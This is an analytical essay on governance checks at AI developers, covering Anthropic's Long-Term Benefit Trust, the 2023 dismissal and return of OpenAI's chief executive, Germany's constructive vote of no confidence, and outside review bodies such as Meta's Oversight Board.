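The trustees started slowly. The committee of 2021 was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive who held one of the trust's seats, did not join until about 2024. The trustees later elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Their fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust then had four of the board's seven seats, a majority, more than a year before the promised deadline.

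The trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the director elected by investors, Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie between the two groups unless he had a conflict of interest.

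The timing makes this more serious than an ordinary vacancy. In September Anthropic amended its charter, and its plan to give the founders 50.1% of the votes became public. The board was therefore preparing the largest change in Anthropic's governance since 2023 while the trust's directors were not a majority of those in office. Nobody has shown that the directors disagreed about the plan, and the trustees could have filled the seat at any time. Five months is a long time to leave the deciding seat on a board empty, even if good directors with no conflict of interest with a fast-growing AI company may be hard to find. Loops suspects that such a conflict was why Kreps resigned.

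Only one of the first five trustees remained in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust. The other four had been Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's arrival in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant.

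Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in between and had left by late October. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs and said that the trust needed people who understood AI's place in competition between countries.

The newer trustees know a lot about government, security and economic crises, but none is mainly known for research on AI safety, one of the four fields of expertise that Anthropic originally listed. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This gap matters more if the trustees must decide whether their directors are wrong about the danger of a model than if they only have to choose sensible directors, since Bernanke has probably judged more senior candidates than most AI researchers have. They could consult outside specialists, including METR, an evaluator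 with staff inside Anthropic, but they would still have to know when to ask and whom to believe. Christiano, the best-known AI safety specialist among the original trustees, now oversees a different developer through the OpenAI Foundation.

Anthropic says that its trustees, besides choosing directors, advise the board and management on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. Advice before a model's release could be more useful than a threat to dismiss directors afterwards, because managers can act on it without admitting defeat. But advice leaves little public evidence. If Anthropic released a model on time, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had approved of the decision, had opposed it unsuccessfully or had never discussed it.

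The record therefore covers the routine parts of the structure much better than the parts meant for a crisis.

| Part of the structure | What has happened | What remains untested in a public conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | The trustees elected four | Whether they would elect someone the founders strongly opposed |
| Removing directors | Kreps resigned | Whether the trustees would dismiss a director |
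| Choosing trustees | All but one of the first group have left | Whether colleagues would re-elect a trustee who had started a fight |
| Notice and information | The rights exist on paper | What happens when the company refuses a request |
| Override | The structure survived the listing | Whether anyone would use it, or back down because of it |
| Founders' share | It took effect at the listing | What happens when the founders can't agree |

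The listing was a partial test of the trust. Anthropic needed more than $100 billion and could have dropped the trust to please investors, but it kept it. At the same time, it gave its founders a majority of the general votes, so the listing reduced the influence of public investors without requiring the founders to give anything up. A much harder test would be a dispute in which the trustees wanted to delay a profitable model and the founders did not.

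### Is the trust too strong or too weak?

Some critics think the trust has too much power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from investors who want a profit and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of that profit to sacrifice. They think this conflict may be impossible to manage.

Fried and Reiter's main evidence is cases in which such guardians defeated their own purpose. In an interview with Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, Fried pointed out that Altman got his job back, while the OpenAI directors who had worried about safety lost theirs. The Ben & Jerry's boycott ended with the local licensee holding permanent rights to sell in the West Bank. Fried and Reiter also note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not set up a similar body at the companies they started after leaving OpenAI.

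Three companies are a very small sample, and Ben & Jerry's arrangement had lasted two decades before the boycott. The cases show that a guardian with legal power can lose badly if investors, staff or the owner have ways to retaliate. But they don't show that the companies would have been safer without one. Without an independent board, Ben & Jerry's would probably have gone on selling ice cream in the West Bank anyway.

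Fried nevertheless prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, because a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He expects the trustees would back off before investors had to use this "kill switch", so the trust could influence the company's direction without going too far. He also thinks the trust has drawbacks even when it works, because managers and investors need more people to agree in a fast-moving business.

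Other critics say the same override makes the trust too weak. Investors would have the strongest reason to remove the trustees when a dangerous model was most profitable, which is also when the public would most need the trustees to hold firm. Anthropic replies that such a structure is rarely right on the first try. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and designed the override as a "failsafe" whose threshold rises as the company gains experience and the stakes grow.

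The right threshold for abolishing the trust is hard to judge without knowing who holds the votes. Under a requirement of 85% of all votes, any group of shareholders with more than 15% could have blocked an attempt before the listing. If the same rule applied to the general votes after the listing, public investors and all other Class A holders could not abolish the trust without the founders, even if they were unanimous, because together they have only 49.9%. The founders would need the support of about 70% of the Class A votes, so holders of just over 30% of those votes could block them.

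Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the founders need the employees instead, which leads to a similar conclusion. When Fried made his argument, months before Anthropic published the new share structure, the threat to the trustees appeared to come from investors. It now seems to come mainly from the founders. The trust is safer from the stock market than it was, but less independent of the people who run the company, whose decisions it is most likely to have to question.

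This may still be a reasonable arrangement while the founders stay. They created the trust voluntarily, have promised to give away most of their shares, and need the employees' support to overrule it. In the filing, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But a good check should work even if the founders change their minds, which is when the trust would currently have the most difficulty. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

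The argument about the override is hard to settle because the public has not seen the rules. Loops found no clause in the charter letting shareholders override the trustees. The charter allows the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Neither was a separate voting agreement, which might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Loops thought Anthropic might publish both during the listing. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust as opaque.

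The designers published an outline, which is more than many private companies do, but it left out the numbers that determine whether the protections work. Morley and colleagues wrote that shareholders need a "sufficient percentage" of the company for a "sufficient period" to enforce the trust, but gave neither figure, nor the threshold for the override. A voting threshold doesn't seem to be the kind of commercial secret that competitors could exploit. A company that asks people to trust an arrangement made for the public's benefit should publish the terms.

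Another complaint is that the founders helped choose the people who would oversee them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic answered in 2023 that its board had searched for a year for thoughtful people of strong character, and that the trustees would choose their own successors.

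The company's answer has become stronger with time, because only one of the trustees in office in October belonged to the group that the board had picked. But the first trustees elected the next ones, and had to consult the directors and the chief executive first. Under these rules, a group can stay friendly to the founders for a long time without anyone ordering it to. The trustees' backgrounds have changed a good deal, which is some evidence that trustees don't simply choose people like themselves, but it doesn't show how willing they are to disagree with Dario Amodei.

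The most practical criticism is that the trustees can't stop a model's release themselves. Bilanz reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but for releases this appears to be true only indirectly. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier also found no explicit requirement that management leave the decision on a dangerous model to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation's safety committee can order a halt.

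To stop a release at Anthropic, the trustees would have to learn of it in time. They would then have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed. Those directors would need to win a majority at a board meeting, the board would have to instruct the chief executive, and he would have to comply. The trust's directors could outvote the other three if all four of their seats were filled. If one were vacant, the chief executive could break a three-three tie under the charter as it stood in October, so the attempt would probably fail.

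Earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain decisions listed in a secret agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five people, so the trust's four directors would have needed one more vote. Anthropic dropped that rule from the charter in September 2026, which strengthened the trust in this respect, although other agreements may still give the investors' director some powers.

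Anthropic's defence is that the board, not the trust, should make the important decisions, and that directors will decide differently if they answer to the trustees as well as to shareholders. This argument has some merit. The trustees have other jobs, and a director who attends every board meeting will usually know more about a model than they do. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, both held seats that the trust fills. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan heads a drug company and has experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell.

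This defence works better for slow decisions, such as how much to spend on security over the next few years, than for a release a few days away. Before a release, having appointed good directors helps only if they see the danger themselves. If the trust has to replace them first, it will probably be too late.

### Making a trust harder to sideline

Another developer could keep Anthropic's basic idea, a special share held by people who don't profit from it, and fix several of its weaknesses with small changes. A vacancy like the one in 2026 would matter much less if the charter let the trust's remaining directors cast the vacant seat's vote until the trustees filled it. Their majority would then survive a resignation. The trustees would have less reason to hurry, so the charter should also set a deadline for filling the seat.

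The trustees could also have the power to delay a release, perhaps for 30 days and only on grounds of catastrophic risk. This would give them time to question management and replace directors if necessary, without putting them in charge of the product. Managers may reasonably object that a month is a long time in this industry, so the charter could limit how often the trustees may use the power and require them to publish their reasons afterwards.

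Deciding who should be able to abolish the trust would be harder. If nobody can, a bad group of trustees could stay in power indefinitely by electing one another. If investors can, the trust may fail when safety is expensive, and if founders can, it may fail when the founders are the problem. A developer could require the consent of two groups unlikely to share a motive, such as a supermajority of outside shareholders and a court that has heard evidence that the trustees abandoned the purpose. Abolishing the trust would then be slow, so the trustees would need terms longer than a year only if annual re-election proved to make them timid.

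## The power to dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's directors, but in a serious conflict with management those directors would depend mainly on their power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board used the same power against Sam Altman in November 2023, and a law firm's investigation later found that the directors had acted within their authority. But within five days of dismissing him, they had agreed to take him back, and most of them had agreed to leave.

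### Four votes out of six

OpenAI still had its 2019 structure, in which the nonprofit's board controlled the business. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left during 2023 without being replaced, leaving six. Altman, board chair and co-founder Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, who neither worked there nor owned shares in it, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur whom The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes as a director since 2018.

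Removing Altman took four votes, so Sutskever and all three outside directors had to agree. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his testimony under oath in October 2025, when a lawyer for OpenAI questioned him as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever said he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. The board had held the power to do so for years, but he said it wasn't feasible until enough directors had left that the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

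The three outside directors asked Sutskever to compile a memo. The 52-page document accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear".

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced it half an hour later. OpenAI (2023) said they dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay in his job, but he resigned within hours, as did three senior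 researchers. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, had little notice.

On Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the directors began to discuss it. That weekend they also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but the talks soon ended. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

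On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Murati wanted to rehire them. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly turned down the job. Shear, too, proved an unreliable ally, threatening to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

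By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. Four directors remained after Friday's vote, and the three besides Sutskever had not publicly changed their minds, so a majority of the board may still have supported the dismissal.

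Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* reports that the old board had still refused to give specific reasons for firing him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, and its other members were former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. As concessions to the old directors, D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back, and Altman accepted an investigation.

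Altman formally returned on 29 November. He and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees, and thanked Microsoft's leaders, who "were ready to welcome all of us".

### What later evidence added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but no full report. The lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are consistent, because a board can be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The lawyers criticised the process more clearly,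 finding that the directors had acted in a hurry and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Still, a finding that Altman had to be removed would have reopened the crisis they had just helped to end. After the review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

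WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. These accounts can both be true, because the directors could have concluded that they couldn't oversee safety without being able to believe the chief executive, even if they didn't think any product was dangerous.

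The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit produced more testimony about Altman's honesty. Murati said that Altman had told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, so they had reason to select the most damaging parts. The jury found for OpenAI, but it was not asked to decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

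The testimony also showed how little of the evidence the directors had checked. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. One section accused Altman of misrepresenting to her what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about putting the model GPT-4 Turbo through a safety review. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had named other people for the directors to consult but did not recall any discussion of consulting them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The accusations may have been true, but when staff demanded an explanation, the directors' evidence came largely from one executive, Murati, who now wanted Altman back.

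Two smaller disputes remain open. Sutskever testified that the other directors, Toner most of all, were much more supportive of the Anthropic merger than he was. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic and that he was wrong about the others' support. Altman has claimed that he was going to accept his dismissal until others fought it. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #16* that, according to an investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Altman instead went home and gathered advisers to plan his return.

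### Why a valid power failed

The board could choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for that person or invest in the company. A dismissal lasts only if enough staff and funders would rather stay under a new leader than take their best alternative. Staff decisions at an AI company are hard to predict because each employee's choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

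Suppose each employee's shares are worth *W* if everyone stays and *Wq* if only a fraction *q* of the staff stays. Leaving is worth *O* to each employee. An employee who cares only about money stays if they expect *Wq* to be greater than *O*, which means expecting more than a fraction *O* / *W* of the staff to stay.

Let *W* be $2 million if employees can soon sell some of their shares for cash, and $1 million if that sale falls through. Let *O* be $400,000 for someone who has to find a job alone, and $900,000 if a rich company offers to hire the whole team. The table shows what fraction of the staff an employee must expect to stay before staying is worthwhile.

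| | Share sale goes ahead | Share sale falls through |
|---|---|---|
| Employees must find jobs alone | 20% | 40% |
| A rich company will hire everyone | 45% | 90% |

The situation facing OpenAI's directors moved from the top left of this table towards the bottom right in one weekend. The dismissal threatened a pending share sale, led by the investor Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft then gave the staff a place they could move to together. In the bottom-right case, an employee would still get $1 million if everyone stayed and $900,000 by leaving, but would leave if they expected more than a tenth of the others to go. A public letter is powerful here because it shows employees what their colleagues plan to do.

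The 745 people who signed the letter might not all have moved to Microsoft. Signing carried little risk, and if the letter worked, they would get Altman back, keep their shares and never have to leave. Some may have signed because they admired him, and others because they feared retaliation, a fear Toner says was common among employees. But the directors had no safe way to find out how many were bluffing.

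Suppose the directors value OpenAI at 100 under a new leader with its staff in place, at 60 under Altman, and at 10 with hardly any staff. If the staff stay with probability *p*, dismissing Altman and refusing to back down has an expected value of 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 60 from keeping him only if *p* is above about 56%. On Friday the directors seem to have thought the staff would almost certainly stay. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and WilmerHale found that the board did not anticipate destabilising the company. By Monday *p* looked close to zero, so taking Altman back was the better choice even for directors who still believed they had been right to dismiss him.

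A director who preferred an OpenAI without its staff to one led by Altman could have ignored the threat, and Toner's remark about the mission came close to that position. The position can be defended if the company is doing serious harm and closing it would stop the harm. But if OpenAI had closed, many of the same people would probably have built similar systems at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

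The outside directors' lack of shares widened the gap between them and the staff. It kept money out of their judgment, as the structure's designers intended, but it also meant they were risking other people's wealth and none of their own. Some insiders had large stakes. By 2026 Sutskever put his remaining stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News, although he testified that he had not worried about losing his shares during the crisis.

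Novo Nordisk also removed its chief executive. His successor took over about three months after the announcement, and the decision was not reversed. No rival was offering to hire all the company's employees, and a drug maker keeps its patents and factories when people leave. An AI developer depends more on a small group of researchers whom competitors want to hire, so its board needs more support before it dismisses a chief executive.

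### Germany: no dismissal without a successor

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was meant to solve a related problem. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, parliament could force out a chancellor without agreeing on a replacement, and the president could also dismiss him. The republic had about 20 governments in less than 14 years. By the summer of 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of seats, enough to bring down any government, but they could never have formed one.

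Maier (2023) describes Article 67 of the Basic Law as a deliberate change from Weimar's Article 54. Under Article 67, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote, and the president must then appoint the winner. Lawyers call this procedure a constructive vote of no confidence. Iceland's council borrowed the idea for its draft.

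The Bundestag has used the procedure only twice. *Willy Brandt nach dem Misstrauensvotum im Bundestag*, from German History in Documents and Images, explains that several members had left Chancellor Willy Brandt's coalition over his conciliatory policy towards the Eastern bloc. The opposition believed it had the votes to replace him with its leader, Rainer Barzel. On 27 April 1972, Barzel received 247 of the 249 votes he needed.

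Grau's *Auf der Suche nach den fehlenden Stimmen 1972* notes that the ballot was secret. Brandt's party therefore urged its members not to vote, which had the same effect as voting no and left them no chance to defect in secret. The missing votes must have come from Barzel's own side. One opposition member, Julius Steiner, later admitted abstaining and claimed he had received 50,000 marks for it. After reunification, evidence emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid for bribes to keep Brandt in office. When a couple of votes can decide whether a leader is removed, people have a reason to buy them.

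Brandt survived, but neither side could govern effectively, and the deadlock lasted almost seven months. He called a confidence vote in September and lost it on purpose, which allowed an early election. His coalition came out of that November's election stronger, according to the German photo agency picture alliance.

The second attempt succeeded on 1 October 1982. The Free Democrats, the smaller party in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's coalition, had fallen out with him over economic policy and were already negotiating with the opposition. The Bundestag replaced Schmidt with Helmut Kohl by seven votes more than the minimum. Kohl then deliberately lost a confidence vote to bring about an election, which he won in March 1983.

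Article 67 worked as intended in 1982, when Germany had a new chancellor with a working majority on the day it lost the old one. The rule has been used only twice in more than 75 years, but this is weaker evidence that it made Germany stable. The president had also lost most of the powers that made Weimar's chancellors insecure, and fewer parties won seats, so governments might have lasted longer than Weimar's even without the rule.

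The rule's drawback is that a chancellor can stay in office after losing the support of most members, as long as they can't agree on a successor. Under Article 68 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, as published by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the president may dissolve parliament, but only if the chancellor asks for a vote of confidence, loses it and proposes dissolution. Brandt was willing to do so. A chancellor who refused could remain until the next regular election unless members agreed on a successor.

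### A successor rule for an AI company

If OpenAI's bylaws had required the directors to elect a permanent successor in the same vote that dismissed Altman, they would have had to find one first. They would probably have discovered privately that good candidates would refuse the job, instead of learning it in public that weekend. They might also have learned that Murati, despite her complaints, did not want to replace him. A rule that allowed an interim successor would have changed nothing, because the directors did name Murati interim chief executive in their first announcement.

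A successor whom the staff trusted would also have made staying more attractive. In the bottom-right case of the earlier example, if each employee valued working under that person at an extra $500,000, they would stay when they expected more than 40% of their colleagues to stay, rather than more than 90%. The dismissal might still have failed, but the directors would have had a much better chance of making it hold.

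But the rule would fit a company less well than a parliament. A new chancellor mainly needs the votes of the members who have just elected him. At OpenAI, four directors could have elected a successor unanimously and still lost the staff and investors whom that person needed. A board therefore has to find out what those groups will accept, which is hard to do secretly. A company could ask its outside directors to hold regular private conversations with senior staff, so that asking for their views doesn't stand out when a dismissal is near. It could also negotiate funding that doesn't depend on one person remaining chief executive.

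A German-style notice period of 48 hours would have given Altman a chance to answer the accusations, which WilmerHale thought the board should have offered. It would also have given him two days to win over one of the four directors who voted to remove him, enough to reduce the vote to a 3–3 tie. This is a real danger, since Sutskever, one of the four, changed sides within three days. If the board had also needed to choose a successor first, as the German rule requires, and no candidate had accepted, Altman would have stayed in office whatever he had done.

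Some chief executives are too dangerous to keep in office while the board looks for a successor. A charter could let the board suspend the chief executive for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, if it has evidence of serious misconduct or an immediate risk to the public. A deputy chosen in advance would run the company while outside lawyers investigated. The board, not the chief executive, should choose the deputy and confirm that choice every year. This would keep most of the benefit of Germany's rule, because somebody would always be ready to take over, and would remove the worst of its drawbacks.

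Directors would still need evidence they could show to people outside the boardroom. If a dismissal is likely to depend on confidential complaints, the board can first have a law firm interview the witnesses and write a summary that protects them. A longer inquiry is more likely to leak, but OpenAI's directors, who kept their plan secret, then had almost nothing they were willing to tell their own interim chief executive.

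OpenAI's foundation has had clearer legal control since the 2025 restructuring, and Anthropic's employees can now vote on a few matters as well as leave. Neither company's charter can stop staff from following a dismissed leader to a competitor. A stock-market listing changes the bargaining somewhat, because employees of a listed company can usually sell their shares without waiting for a private sale that investors might cancel. But the share price would also react to a dismissal within minutes, and thousands of employees would see how much money they had lost before the board had fully explained its decision.

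## Outside bodies that review decisions

A board whose only strong power is to dismiss managers has to put the whole company at risk to change one decision. A milder check is a review body, a group outside management that examines particular decisions and may be able to overturn them without removing the managers who made them.

Outside review bodies differ in who appoints their members, who pays them, which cases they may take, what information they get, whether their rulings bind the company, and whether they can publish. A body that depends on the company for all six is hard to distinguish from a consultant. Strength in one respect can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a body that can only give advice may still put pressure on the company by publishing that advice.

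### How Meta built its Oversight Board

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook, now called Meta, would create an independent body to hear appeals about what people may post. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, had suggested a kind of supreme court for the company that January. Facebook had already tried and abandoned user votes on its policies.

Facebook published a draft charter for its Oversight Board in January 2019 and asked for comments. By its own count, more than 650 people from 88 countries attended its workshops and round tables, and it received over 1,200 written submissions. It adopted the final charter that September. Facebook had sole authority over the text, so nobody else could block it the way Iceland's parliament blocked the constitutional council's draft.

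The result was the Oversight Board, which is not a board of directors despite its name. Facebook chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other 16 initial members. Since then the Oversight Board has selected its own new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them for three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for how that member decides cases.

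The trust also pays the members and staff. Facebook put $130 million into it at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the trust spends what it has, and Meta decides whether to add more. Meta's latest commitment reportedly runs through 2027. A permanent endowment would remove this dependence. At a 4% return, the trust would need $1 billion to spend $40 million a year. That is more than three times the $130 million and $150 million combined, but a small part of Meta's annual profit.

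Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to examine a post that Meta removed or, since April 2021, one that it left up. A committee of board members picks a few of these cases. Meta can also refer cases and request general advice. It can withdraw a request, as it did in May 2022 after asking for guidance on the war in Ukraine.

A panel of five decides each case. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post itself unless doing so could break the law and, where it can, must also apply it to identical posts in the same context. Meta must respond publicly to the panel's other recommendations, normally within 60 days, but may refuse them.

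### A million appeals and 20 decisions

The Oversight Board's annual reports show how few cases it can take. Users sent it more than 1.1 million appeals between October 2020 and the end of 2021. It published 20 decisions in 2021 and overturned Meta's original decision in 14 of them. In 2023 it issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta in about 90% of them.

These rates are weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong. If Meta got 95% of a million disputed decisions right, it would still make 50,000 mistakes, and a committee looking for mistakes could easily choose 50 cases of which 45 were mistakes. The 2023 figure also includes short summary decisions, which the Oversight Board publishes when Meta has admitted an error after learning that the case was under consideration.

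Those admissions are a real effect. In 2021 the Oversight Board shortlisted 130 cases, and Meta concluded on review that it had been wrong in 51. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise counting decisions that changed after a challenge, not only formal stops, and these corrections would count. But a few dozen corrections a year can't repair moderation on a platform with billions of users, so the Oversight Board can be worth its cost only through its effect on Meta's rules.

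### The suspension of Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the Capitol, and referred the case to the Oversight Board two weeks later. In May the Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him, but found that the company's rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty. It wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing such a penalty and then asking the Board to settle the matter. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules would support.

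Facebook responded in June by suspending Trump for two years and publishing a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest. It restored his accounts in early 2023. The ruling therefore changed the outcome of a case that the company's most powerful people cared about, but it left Facebook to decide whether Trump could return and to write the new rule.

The case also exposed the Oversight Board's limited access to information. The board had asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven, including some about how the platform's design had spread Trump's posts, and answered two only in part. That September the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a programme called cross-check, which shielded many prominent users from ordinary enforcement. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and later conceded that it should not have said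 so.

### Advice that Meta can refuse

In June 2023 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as required, but declined to follow the recommendation, which was not binding. By then, Cambodia's government had barred 22 members of the Oversight Board from the country.

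Other advice has had more effect. Meta used to remove nearly every post that used "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to refer to a person it had designated as dangerous. The Oversight Board found that the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase, and argued in 2024 that the blanket ban silenced ordinary speech by Muslims and Arabic speakers. Meta agreed to end the ban, a change that affects far more posts than all the Board's binding rulings together.

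The Oversight Board's five-year review, published in December 2025, reported that Meta had acted on about three quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. That share is respectable, but the Board itself judged whether Meta had acted, and it counted small changes, such as a clearer explanation in a help page, together with large ones, such as the end of a worldwide ban. The figure also doesn't show which changes Meta would have made anyway.

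In January 2025 Meta made its largest changes to content moderation in years without asking the Oversight Board for advice. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped searching automatically for many less serious violations. In April the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and urged it to study their effects on human rights, but the Board could not reverse them. The Board also decides cases largely under Meta's own rules, so Meta can obey every ruling and still change future ones by changing the rules.

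The Oversight Board continued to gain work afterwards. Late in 2025 Meta asked the board which countries to leave out if it extended Community Notes, its replacement for fact-checkers, beyond the United States. Meta had taken no advice on whether to adopt Community Notes in the first place. In January 2026 the board took its first case about a permanently disabled account, a common complaint that it had not handled before.

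The shaheed decision and Meta's funding of five years of published criticism are hard to explain if the Oversight Board is a public-relations exercise, as some critics call it. But those critics are right that the Board has little influence over the decisions that matter most to Meta's business, such as how it ranks posts, what its products encourage and when it rewrites its policies. An AI developer that copied the whole design could still leave training, release dates and internal use of its models to management.

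### Google's nine-day council

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside council on AI ethics, on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Google had chosen all the members and did not have to follow their advice.

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one member of the council, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google concluded that the council could not work as intended and closed it before its first meeting.

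Any council on a divisive subject will include people whom some employees dislike, so the choice of one member is not enough to explain why Google's council failed. Meta's Oversight Board has also had controversial members and has survived. It had a trust, fixed terms and a published charter that Meta could not amend alone, whereas Google's council had only an announcement. The members of Google's council also had little reason to defend it, because it had no power. Google had not consulted its staff beforehand, and a consultation might at least have revealed the objection in private.

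### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, a London AI company, sought much stronger protection when Google bought it in 2014. Its founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, reported that the agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google never published the members' names or an account of their work, so outsiders could not tell whether the board functioned.

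The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that a single corporation should not control a technology this powerful. Olson (2021) reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* that the talks had failed and that managers told staff in April 2021. Instead, a review council of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

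By then the founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. In 2014, when others also wanted to buy the company, the founders could have refused to sell until they had a complete governance structure. Google also had a reasonable objection, since it was paying for the research and would be held responsible for any harm the research caused.

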